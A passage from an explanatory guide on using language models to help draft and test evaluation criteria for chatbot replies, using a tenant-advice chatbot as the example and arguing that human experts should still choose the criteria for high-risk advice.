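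People may also leave a criterion vague on purpose. Szymanski and colleagues found that some participants did so because the point needed further discussion. A model that rewrites "appropriate for this patient" as a precise rule may make the criterion easier to score, but it also settles a question a dietitian had left open.

Models can help apply human standards once people have chosen them. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) trained models to assess writing quality and used them to select among several revisions of a draft. Nine experienced writers preferred the selected versions 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the model's scores differed by more than one point. This is better than chance, but the writers still disagreed with the model often enough that the developer would want people to check a sample.

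### Four ways to use model statements

The evidence supports using models to draft questions and to turn vague remarks into clear ones. Szymanski and colleagues recommend this, and also recommend using models for basic checks that a reply follows the request. They would have experts write criteria before seeing any outputs, and collect lay users' criteria during usability tests. Nobody has tested this workflow yet, and their own counts suggest that experts should also see the outputs if the budget allows. For the tenant chatbot, a model can turn "that's a big leap" into a draft question, and the adviser can say whether it captures what she meant.

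Models can also widen the checklist's coverage. The combined set's lead on consistency is the best evidence for this, though it may partly reflect the larger number of sources. The developer should collect the models' statements separately and not show them to the advisers until the think-aloud sessions are over. She then shows the advisers only the criteria that they didn't mention themselves and asks them to accept, change or reject each one. If they accept 6 of 20, a short meeting has added six criteria to the checklist. She should still be cautious about the accepted criteria, because it is easier to agree with a sensible suggestion than to notice a fault unprompted.

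Using model statements in a pilot is even safer, because the developer can discard them afterwards. Before she pays any advisers, she can run the statements through the whole process to check whether the sorting prompt loses items, the questions make sense and the judge can answer them. She shouldn't use the pilot to decide how many advisers she needs or to predict which faults they will notice. Simulated people tend to have less trouble than real ones, so a pilot may also make the replies look easier to follow than they are.

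Model statements can reasonably replace human ones entirely for some low-risk jobs, such as sorting drafts into rough groups, if the resulting checklist agrees well with fresh human scores. People still have to provide those scores. For advice that could lead someone to lose a deposit or a home, the current evidence doesn't support leaving people out of the choice of criteria. A developer who can afford only one housing adviser would do better to hire her for an afternoon and use models for the drafting than to ask five more models what an adviser might say.
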